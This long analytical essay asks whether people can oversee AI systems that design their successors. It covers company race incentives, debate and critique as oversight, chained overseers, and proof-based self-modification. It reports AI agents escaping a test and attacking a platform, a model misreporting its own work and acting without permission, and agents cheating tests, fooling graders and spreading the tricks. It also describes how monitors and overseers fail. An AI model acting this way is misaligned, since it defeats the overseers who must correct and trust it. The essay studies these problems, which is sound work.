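Getting news about a rival sooner at first makes matters worse, then better. If the news takes three years to arrive, a company that keeps racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped runs a large risk of disaster, so it may as well stop at the agreed time. If the news takes one year, waiting for proof is safe enough to be tempting, and the agreement collapses. If it takes six months, a company that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow soon enough to make the risk worth taking.

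The example shows that publishing a little more information may not help companies that barely trust each other, but its delays are not forecasts. In it, disaster strikes after one year of development on average, which is why companies would risk relying on such an untrustworthy rival at all.

Reviewing designs is harder for companies to coordinate than stopping. A rival will eventually notice that a company has stopped, because no new models appear, but a skipped review leaves no obvious trace. A company may also keep its best systems to itself. A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two companies that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Both race when the risk of disaster is low, and the leader waits for safety research to catch up when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome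 is possible. If companies can hide new capabilities until release, a company that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

The second paper is also somewhat encouraging, because faster safety research makes restraint more likely. Tools that let engineers understand a design in an hour rather than a week might similarly reduce what a company gives up by reviewing it. But Fudenberg and Koh found that racing could remain an equilibrium even if safety research advanced almost as fast as AI.

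### Research that does not wait for a reader

Some researchers are trying to remove the human reader from AI research altogether. In *Nature* in 2026, Chris Lu and colleagues described the AI Scientist, which comes up with a machine learning idea, writes the code, runs the experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. In an earlier trial, one of three papers from the system scored well enough with human reviewers to be accepted at a conference workshop. The researchers had chosen which papers to submit and afterwards found errors in them, including wrong citations. They had reason to read the papers because their reputations were at stake. But anyone who uses the system to its full capacity will leave most of its work unread.

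Start-ups have similar aims. Recursive, founded by the AI researcher Richard Socher and others, wants to build AI that improves itself. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes Intology in his newsletter *Import AI 468*. The company's stated goal is to automate research and development, and its software, Locus, turns a language model into a research agent. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well an AI system can improve an existing model through further training, Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1% on its own and 44.7% with Locus. Locus also designed and trained a language model that the software company Bubble now uses, with 2.8 times fewer errors than before and at 105 times lower cost.

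Bubble has an obvious reason to check that its new model works, but much less reason to pay somebody to find out why Locus designed it that way. PostTrainBench likewise verified Intology's scores and looked for cheating, because a score obtained by cheating would be worthless. This did not require understanding every choice Locus made in training the models.

Secrecy further weakens the motive to understand these systems, since outsiders can't reward work they can't see. Anthropic had a reasonable commercial motive for redacting parts of METR's assessment, but withholding such evidence also leaves customers and investors with little basis for comparing how well companies understand their own systems. A company that spends more on understanding will then find it hard to charge more for its products.

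### What ignorance costs a company

Companies do pay for some understanding of their models. Anthropic employs a team of interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of its models. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including the interpretability company Goodfire, would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would accept the expense and intrusion if it had no interest in the answers.

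One reason for the interest is that faults in AI research can be expensive. If a flaw in the training data or code gets into a finished model, the company may have to retrain it, and Bodkin and colleagues warn that the company may never detect the flaw. Skipping checks to save time can also cause delays, because a failure can hold up a company's most valuable work. After its agents broke out of a test in July 2026, OpenAI suspended its largest reinforcement learning run, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company had not said when the run would resume.

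The clearest case of a company putting caution ahead of speed is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it confirmed on September 28, 2026. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had been days or weeks from its debut. It was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more inclined to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

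OpenAI gave up a more capable product that was almost ready to sell, which is evidence that companies have some incentive to look for faults. But the tests measured what the model did, so they gave OpenAI only behavioural understanding. The company could cancel the release without knowing which part of the training had made the model less honest. Customers would also have noticed these faults, because an agent that misreports its own work is a poor product. A company has much less commercial reason to look for a fault that might only appear two models later. Zeff also described the decision as rare for a major developer.

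The law could add to these costs. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident, in which experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

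No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Whether or not this defence holds, the worry about being singled out makes sense in the two-company game, where a charge on only one company leaves its rival free to skip.

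The penalty might be trivial or enormous, depending on how a court counts violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. The complaint names two OpenAI entities and says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, which one of OpenAI's heaviest internal users can spend on agents in under three weeks. If the court instead found that OpenAI had misled a million users and counted each user as a violation, the total would be $5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices under court order, which could matter more than the fines.

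The same complaint illustrates why the chance of being caught matters. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. If a company were penalized only for the failures it disclosed, and it disclosed about a third of them, each penalty would have to be about three times as large to have the same effect as penalizing every failure. Such a rule would also give the company a reason to disclose less.

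Even if California's suit succeeds, it might do little to help people understand AI systems. California objects that OpenAI failed to contain and monitor its agents, and a company can build a stronger barrier around a system without learning how it works. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two days after the suit, lists alignment, isolated test environments, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. Much of that list would work equally well on a system whose design nobody had studied.

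OpenAI doesn't claim that its present incentives are sufficient. Its policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "government interventions that shift incentives" as part of pacing AI development. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any of the most advanced reinforcement learning runs. A company could document its own training voluntarily, but in the two-company game, a company that wants to review has good reason to ask for a rule that also binds its rival.

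### Drexler's case against self-modifying agents

If developers had little use for AI systems that rewrite themselves, it would matter less whether anyone had a motive to understand them. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a case of this kind in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler notes that AI research consists of tasks, such as writing code, choosing designs and running tests. Developers can automate these tasks one at a time with separate systems, which Drexler calls services. As the services improve, they speed up the research that produces better services. AI technology then improves recursively, though no single system changes itself.

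Drexler argued that by the time anyone could build a powerful agent that rewrites itself, developers would already have highly capable services for whatever they wanted done. Self-modifying agents would become easier to build, but would "lose their instrumental value". He also argued that oversight need not slow progress much, because people can guide and monitor research without taking part in each step. He thought effective oversight would be valuable in itself, since customers want designs that serve their purpose.

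Much of this fits practice in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI spread the work of improving their models across many agents and engineers, and no released model is known to rewrite its own weights. People still make the strategic decisions, which fits Drexler's view that there is little competitive pressure to hand them to AI. The cancellation of Astra also supports his claim that customers want systems that respect their instructions.

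But developers also sell general-purpose agents, and the same model may write code, plan an experiment and judge the result. Some self-modification has proved useful too, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own scaffold. Drexler might reply that this is a modest kind of self-modification, and that a separate service could have written the same improvements. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that the separate service would be cheaper.

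Oversight has also slowed things down more than Drexler suggested. Code review is a bottleneck at Anthropic, which gives the company a reason to review less. Supervising from outside the loop avoids the bottleneck only if the monitoring works. If California's account is right, OpenAI's monitoring missed an attack that lasted more than two days.

The larger difficulty is that Drexler's argument concerns AI that modifies itself, not AI that designs its successors. One service might choose the training data, another write the code, and a third test the result. Even if each kept to its task and never changed itself, together they could produce a model whose design no person had followed. Dividing the work creates natural places to check it, but someone still has to think the checks are worth doing.

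### How strong the incentive is

Taken literally, premise 2b is false. OpenAI abandoned a release because of what its tests found, Anthropic pays people to study how its models work internally, and both companies lose time and money when their systems go wrong. They have a strong incentive to know about bad behaviour that would soon hurt them, but a weaker one when the harm would fall mainly on others or appear much later.

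Companies have even less incentive to understand why their systems are designed as they are. A customer can notice that an agent lies about its work but can't tell whether anyone at the company knows why the agent's training data has a particular mix. An engineer who spends a day finding out has no visible result if the answer is reassuring, while releasing a better model a month earlier brings in revenue and attention immediately. Nobody has measured the two incentives on a common scale, but companies' requests for rules that bind everyone suggest that the incentive for speed is usually stronger.

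The argument about oversight requires only that much. If a company wants to understand a design but always has something more urgent to do, the design goes unstudied, just as it would at a company that didn't care. But this version of the premise depends on how much companies gain from speed and lose from faults, and courts, customers and governments can change both.

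## Whether people can oversee what they do not understand

People might be able to supervise a design that nobody has studied. Premise 3 is that oversight requires understanding, but there seem to be many everyday counterexamples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Shepherds direct dogs without knowing any neuroscience, and hospital managers supervise surgeons whose operations they could not perform.

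Whether these examples refute the premise depends on what the overseer has to do. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act, and enough control to do so. A nurse who sees a patient develop a rash understands enough to stop the drug, but choosing a better one takes more knowledge. Similarly, behavioural understanding may be enough to switch an AI system off, but repairing it usually takes design understanding, such as knowing what its training rewarded.

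Premise 3 is therefore false if "understand" means knowing the system's mechanism, and almost true by definition if it only means being able to recognise a failure. The remaining dispute is over whether people can recognise a system's failures when they know neither how it works nor why its designer built it that way.

### What the everyday cases depend on

Grace and colleagues list drugs as the counterexample. Overseeing drugs depends on trials, in which researchers give a compound to a few people, then to many more, and compare them with people who did not get it. The results apply to later patients because they take the same compound.

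If a failure has probability *p* on each use, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *n* reaches about 3/*p*. So if 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that an AI agent does something seriously wrong in fewer than one task in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 tasks without such a failure. If a person needs ten minutes to check each task, checking them all would take 5,000 hours, or about a month for 30 people.

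People would have to repeat the whole test for each new version of the agent, because a track record only covers the version that was tested. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release, was less honest about its own work than its predecessor, so anyone relying on the earlier model's record would have overestimated its honesty. If AI systems redesign an agent every month, people may never finish testing one version before the next replaces it.

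Unlike doctors, testers of AI can run thousands of copies of a system at once and replay the same situation as often as they like. But the test tasks have to resemble real ones. If a system can tell that it is being tested and behaves better then, as Selsam fears, even 30,000 tests without a failure prove little. Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, and that reviewing only its outputs misses some kinds of error. They conclude that people have to supervise agents while the agents are running.

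The shepherd and the hospital manager rely on more than testing. A sheepdog wants food and approval, much as its ancestors did, and can do only limited harm before the shepherd calls it back. A surgeon presumably doesn't want patients to die and could lose a licence for carelessness. The manager can also ask other surgeons whether an operation was competent.

An AI system that another AI has just redesigned lacks most of these safeguards. Its tendencies come from whatever its latest training rewarded, so people can't assume it shares their motives, and it has no career to lose. Thousands of copies can make the same mistake at once. If the mistake affects the training of a successor, withdrawing the first system won't fix the successor. But other AI systems may be expert enough to judge its work, as colleagues judge the surgeon's.

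### Debate and critique

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues define scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models reliably, through labels, rewards or critiques, in a way that still works once the models reach broadly human-level performance. No such models existed in 2022, so they used sandwiching, a method Cotra had proposed a year earlier. Researchers choose a task at which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and the researchers use experts or an answer key to check how well they did.

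In the first such experiment, participants answered specialised exam questions, or questions about 5,000-word stories that they had five minutes to read. They could consult a chat assistant that often made mistakes. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant did alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. People can therefore learn more by questioning an unreliable source than by trusting or ignoring it. But the results came from only four people per task, and the assistant was not trying to mislead them.

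Debate is meant for overseeing AI systems that might mislead. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge, each rewarded for winning. In their example, the judge wants to know where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind.

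The judge did not know about the passport problem or the express service, and had to consider only one point at a time. Irving and colleagues base their hope on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim is true, a system trained to win does best by telling the truth. They acknowledge that only experiments can show whether it is.

AI-assisted critique is simpler, because one system does the work and another looks for faults. Suppose an AI writes a program to find the largest number in a list. The program starts with 0 as its answer and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number. The judge reads the program and sees nothing wrong. The critic suggests testing it on a list containing only −3 and −1, and the program returns 0, which isn't in the list. The judge might never have thought of negative numbers, but can confirm the fault by running the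 program once.

### How well the judges do

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker AI models judge stronger ones on programming problems and logic puzzles. In three of the five pairings, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no measurable difference in the other two. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked the criticism rather than taking it on trust. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the second condition makes sense, since a judge who never runs a program on the inputs a critic suggests gains nothing reliable from the suggestion.

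Debate also helps people, though less than supervisors of powerful systems would want. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's answers by weighted voting raised accuracy to 65.3%. Advice from a single AI that argued for one side did not improve accuracy. Results for AI judges were mixed, and some became less accurate.

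Debaters can also win by means unrelated to the truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The study included only debates whose tricks had already swayed at least one AI judge, so tricks chosen at random would probably have had less effect, but training a system to win debates would also select for tricks that work.

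In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics questions, with rewards from a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to give answers the judge rewarded instead of solving the problems, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic in training, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

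In early trials, however, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Limiting criticisms to 150 words stopped this, but also kept the critic from explaining some points properly. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could see that the judge was too easily impressed. Someone supervising a new training method would have no such answers to check against.

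### Chains of overseers

Even a good judge may be too weak to supervise a far more capable system directly. A possible solution is a chain in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises one that is stronger still. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often such chains would succeed.

They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it. Each player has a skill rating like those in chess, and the ratings give the odds:

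chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*S* − *O*)/400))

*S* is the system's rating in that game and *O* is the overseer's. An overseer with the same rating as the system wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

A model's rating in a game may not match its general ability. Engels and colleagues compared the game ratings with general ratings from a public website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. In their fit, the game rating is flat for models too weak to play properly, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and flattens again once extra ability no longer helps. The slope can differ between overseers and the systems they supervise. In the game about hidden faults in programs, for example, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mostly because more capable models were more likely to plant a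 fault that worked.

The table shows how often oversight would succeed against a system whose general rating is 400 points higher, when the chain has the best number of steps.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
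| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. None of these rates would be acceptable for a dangerous system. But the games were simple, the players were models from 2025 or earlier acting out roles, and the estimates assume that the fitted lines continue. The results are better evidence about what makes oversight hard than about how often it will fail in practice.

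A chain makes each contest more even, but the overseer has to win all of them. Suppose again that the system is 400 points ahead, and that an extra point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides. The formula of Engels and colleagues then gives the chance that every step succeeds:

| Overseer's chance against a system of equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
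| 50% | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 91% | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 99% | 91% | 94% | 93% |

If the task gives overseers no natural advantage, a chain of overseers makes oversight less reliable, because each extra step is another chance to fail. If finding a fault is much easier than hiding one, a chain helps, but only up to a point. The calculation treats the steps as independent, but a model whose flaw escapes the first overseer becomes the overseer in the next step, where the same flaw may affect its judgement.

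### Who checks the checker

An AI checker helps people only if they have reason to believe it. A second AI can check the first, but then people need a reason to believe the second, and so on without end. Irving and colleagues recognised this problem, noting that a critic's objection may itself be flawed.

They reply that checking can be easier than making, and that debate can reduce a large claim to one small enough for a person to check. Their example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second figure, so Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the second figure again, and she splits it into one from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15.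 Bob disputes that last figure, so Alice has to name 14 or 15 as a prime, and the judge can easily see that neither is.

The judge only added up Alice's figures and tested one number, without counting the primes. Since each round halves the range, 20 rounds would settle a dispute about the primes below a million. More generally, Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect debaters, a judge capable only of quick calculations can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer would take.

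This answers the regress well when a claim divides into exact parts. Formal proofs work similarly, since a program can check them step by step. This approach helps less with questions such as whether a model will be honest after six months of use. A related difficulty, described in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), is that a debater may give a long, misleading argument that the judge cannot distinguish from a sound one of the same length. If such arguments are easy to produce, debate may never reach a point that the judge can settle.

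People can also use several checkers, but this works well only if the checkers make different mistakes. If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims, and their errors are independent, both will accept only 1%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false statements. In one set of measurements, taken from the models' internal activity, the correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If each model had an error rate of 10%, both would be wrong 4.2% of the time for the same family and 3.3% for different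 families, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

Picking checkers from different families therefore helps less than one might expect. In the same measurements, pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With a second way of reading the models' internal activity, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so pairs from the same family did slightly better. The problem may also grow, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar errors as they become more capable.

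People can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two checkers both accept both claims, they must share an error. But the test misses shared errors when both checkers consistently accept the same false claim and reject its opposite.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

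The models in that study judged each claim separately. AI agents at work often see what other agents have done, which can make their failures even less independent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and told them not to work around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Some cheated anyway, for example by writing code that returned the output the faulty test required.

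Of agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Two isolated agents, each with a 7% chance of cheating, would both cheat about 0.5% of the time. If the second could see the first one's accepted cheat and copied it 94% of the time, both would cheat about 6.6% of the time.

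These agents were doing the work rather than checking it, so the result is only indirect evidence about AI checkers. When Vaid did use an AI reviewer, the reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, even though it was the same model as the workers. But catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 cheated too, although the reviewer had nearly always marked it as rejected.

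Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating when the record did not mark the cheat as accepted. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they saw no warning, 12 when they saw one and 2 when they saw two. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the rates may differ in ordinary work.

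Something similar happened in a Google DeepMind simulation described in Import AI (2026). A hundred agents working on 71 open problems correctly solved 37 in about an hour. One agent then discovered how to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through the agents' shared library, and within 27 minutes they had used it to pass the other 34. If the agents that check AI research share a library with the agents that do it, adding more checkers may provide little extra protection.

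People and AI may miss different faults. An automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. When Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website, it found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of those bugs. The company did not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms. Its engineers had also written the code in question, but Claude now writes most of the company's code, so the author and the reviewer are more likely to share blind spots.

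### AI agents that study oversight

AI systems might also find better ways for people to supervise AI. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment from April in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 investigated how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The weak model, the teacher, labelled examples with its own imperfect answers, and the strong model, the student, learned from them. The agents tried to get the student to do as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Their score was:

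share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% right, the student gets 75% right, and the ceiling is 80%, then the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and recovered 23%. The agents recovered 97% after five more days. Their work totaled 800 hours across the nine copies and cost about $18,000.

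The 97% applies to one set of chat data and two small models. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics but only 47% on code, and their second-best made results on code worse. When Anthropic tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* identifies it as one that had recovered 78% in the original experiment. In that experiment, the agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which probably made the 97% higher than the methods would achieve on new data.

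Results from a follow-up in August transferred better. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct bad behaviour in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the company's safety tests, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. This is encouraging evidence that a weaker model can help train a stronger one, but Anthropic did not check whether the improvement would last through extensive further training.

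The April experiment also directly tested how much overseers need to understand, because some agents cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. Others found the correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, but anyone who looked only at the scores would have counted those entries as successes.

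This supports a narrower version of premise 3. The researchers had to understand the agents' methods well enough to see that some involved no supervision, but they didn't need to know what any weight in the student was for. An AI monitor can do part of this work. In the August study, one read about 1,600 records of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because the agents still tended to mention it in their written reasoning, and warns that future models might not.

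Wen and colleagues say they can still understand and verify the agents' ideas in far less time than they would need to come up with them. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest also training agents to keep their work understandable. Otherwise, people may eventually receive a method with an excellent score and be unable to tell whether it solves the problem or exploits a fault in the scoring.

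## What can be proved about a system that rewrites itself

A proof could settle whether a machine-made design has some property without anyone needing to understand how the design works. In formal verification, people state the property exactly, and a computer checks a proof that the program has it. For example, the faulty program for finding the largest number in a list, which started with 0 as its answer, would pass a thousand tests on lists of positive numbers. But a proof has to cover every list, so an attempt to prove that the answer always appears in the list would fail on lists of negative numbers, even if nobody had thought of them.

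If this worked for AI, it would weaken premise 3. People would still have to understand the property and have reason to trust the checker, but they would not need to read the design. That would help most with systems that redesign themselves faster than anyone can study them.

### Why repeated redesign demands near-certainty

If each redesign of an AI system preserves a safety property with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the property survives *n* redesigns with probability 0.99ⁿ. That is about 0.90 after 10 redesigns and 0.37 after 100. For a 99% chance of surviving 100 redesigns, the property must survive each one with a probability of about 0.9999. Testing could hardly establish that probability, since it would take about 30,000 complete redesigns without a failure.

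Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied proof as a way to keep risk from growing with each redesign. A valid proof is as reliable as its axioms, the assumptions it starts from. If every redesign is proved safe from the same axioms, and those axioms are true, no redesign adds a new chance of failure. If there is a 1% chance that the axioms are false, and nothing else can go wrong, the total risk is 1% after one redesign and still 1% after a hundred.

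The figure of 0.37 holds only if nobody repairs the damage. If overseers notice and undo nine out of ten losses, the chance of losing the property in each redesign falls to 0.001, and the chance of keeping it through 100 redesigns rises to about 0.90. Good monitoring can therefore partly substitute for proof, as long as the system has not also become better at hiding what it lost.

### The Gödel machine

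The best-known design that relies on proof is the Gödel machine, the theoretical self-rewriting program after which the Darwin Gödel Machine is named. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave it some ordinary method for doing its task, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. These describe its hardware, its own code, what its designers know about its surroundings, and its utility function, a formula that measures success. The machine then repeats three steps:

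1. It generates a possible rewrite and tries to prove things about it.
2. It checks whether it has proved that the expected utility of rewriting now is greater than the expected utility of leaving the code as it is.
3. If it has, it carries out the rewrite, which may replace even the part that searches for proofs.

If the machine leaves its code as it is, it can still find a better rewrite later. A proof that rewriting now is better than leaving the code alone therefore also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. The machine can even replace its utility function if the new one is better by the standard of the old one.

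The guarantee is only as good as that standard. If the designers reward a cleaning robot for how little dirt its camera detects, a rewrite that helps it cover the camera faster might count as a provable improvement.

Schmidhuber's machine has stayed a theoretical design, partly because its search for proofs is slow. His first version tries small programs that generate proofs and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If the program it needs has 20 instructions, each chosen from 10 possibilities, that program gets one part in 10²⁰ of the time. Even if the program finished in a single step, the search would take about 3,000 years on a computer running a billion steps a second. The machine could speed up its own search, but it would first have to find a proof that doing so was useful.

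Schmidhuber's Gödel machine might easily prove that it should make one of its subroutines run twice as fast. To prove that a new network architecture would help, it would need axioms from which it could deduce how well the network would learn from real data. Nobody has such axioms, and a faster search for proofs would not supply them. Schmidhuber accepted that the machine has to ignore every improvement whose benefit it can't prove.

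The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids the difficulty by testing its changes instead of proving that they are useful. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, presents another such system as an approximation of Schmidhuber's original design. These systems can find useful changes that no one could prove useful, but they give up the guarantee that a proof would provide.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

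Even a machine with unlimited computing power and excellent axioms would have trouble approving a successor that reasons as it does, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Let *T* be a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of deduction, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Let φ be any statement, and write □φ for "*T* can prove φ". Löb's theorem is:

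if *T* proves (□φ → φ), then *T* proves φ

By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove "if φ has a proof in *T*, then φ is true" (□φ → φ) only when it can already prove φ. Anyone who relies on *T* presumably believes that everything it proves is true, but *T* cannot prove this about itself in general. If φ is 0 = 1, for example, □φ → φ amounts to the claim that *T* never proves a contradiction. A theory that could prove this claim would also prove that 0 = 1.

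The proof uses a sentence about its own provability. A technique of the logician Kurt Gödel produces a sentence ψ that is equivalent, within *T*, to "if *T* can prove ψ, then φ". Assume that *T* proves □φ → φ. The argument then runs inside *T*:

1. If ψ has a proof, then *T* can also prove that it has one, since checking a proof is a mechanical calculation.
2. From ψ and the fact that ψ has a proof, φ follows. So if ψ has a proof, φ has one too.
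3. By the assumption, if φ has a proof, φ is true. So if ψ has a proof, φ is true.
4. The last sentence of step 3 is equivalent to ψ, so *T* has now proved ψ.
5. Since ψ has a proof, step 3 gives φ.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed what this means for an agent that acts only when it can prove that the action is safe. Such an agent might consider building a smarter successor that follows the same rule. It can't approve the successor's actions one at a time, because an agent that could predict them all in detail would already be as smart as the successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The agent has to argue in general terms:

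- The successor will take an action only if it has proved that the action is safe.
- Whatever the successor proves about safety is true.
- Therefore every action the successor takes will be safe.

If the successor uses the same theory *T*, the second line of the argument requires *T* to prove, for every action *a*, that □(*a* is safe) → (*a* is safe). By Löb's theorem, *T* then proves that every action is safe. A theory that supports the argument therefore can't be used to distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones. If the agent uses a theory that can distinguish them, the argument fails, and the agent can't use it to approve even an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

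The agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes one way to arrange this with a sequence of theories. The first, *T*₀, is standard set theory. Each later theory, *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, is the previous theory plus the assumption that whatever the previous theory proves is true. An agent using *T*₇ can approve a successor using *T*₆, which can approve one using *T*₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses *T*₀ and cannot justify another rewrite by the same argument.

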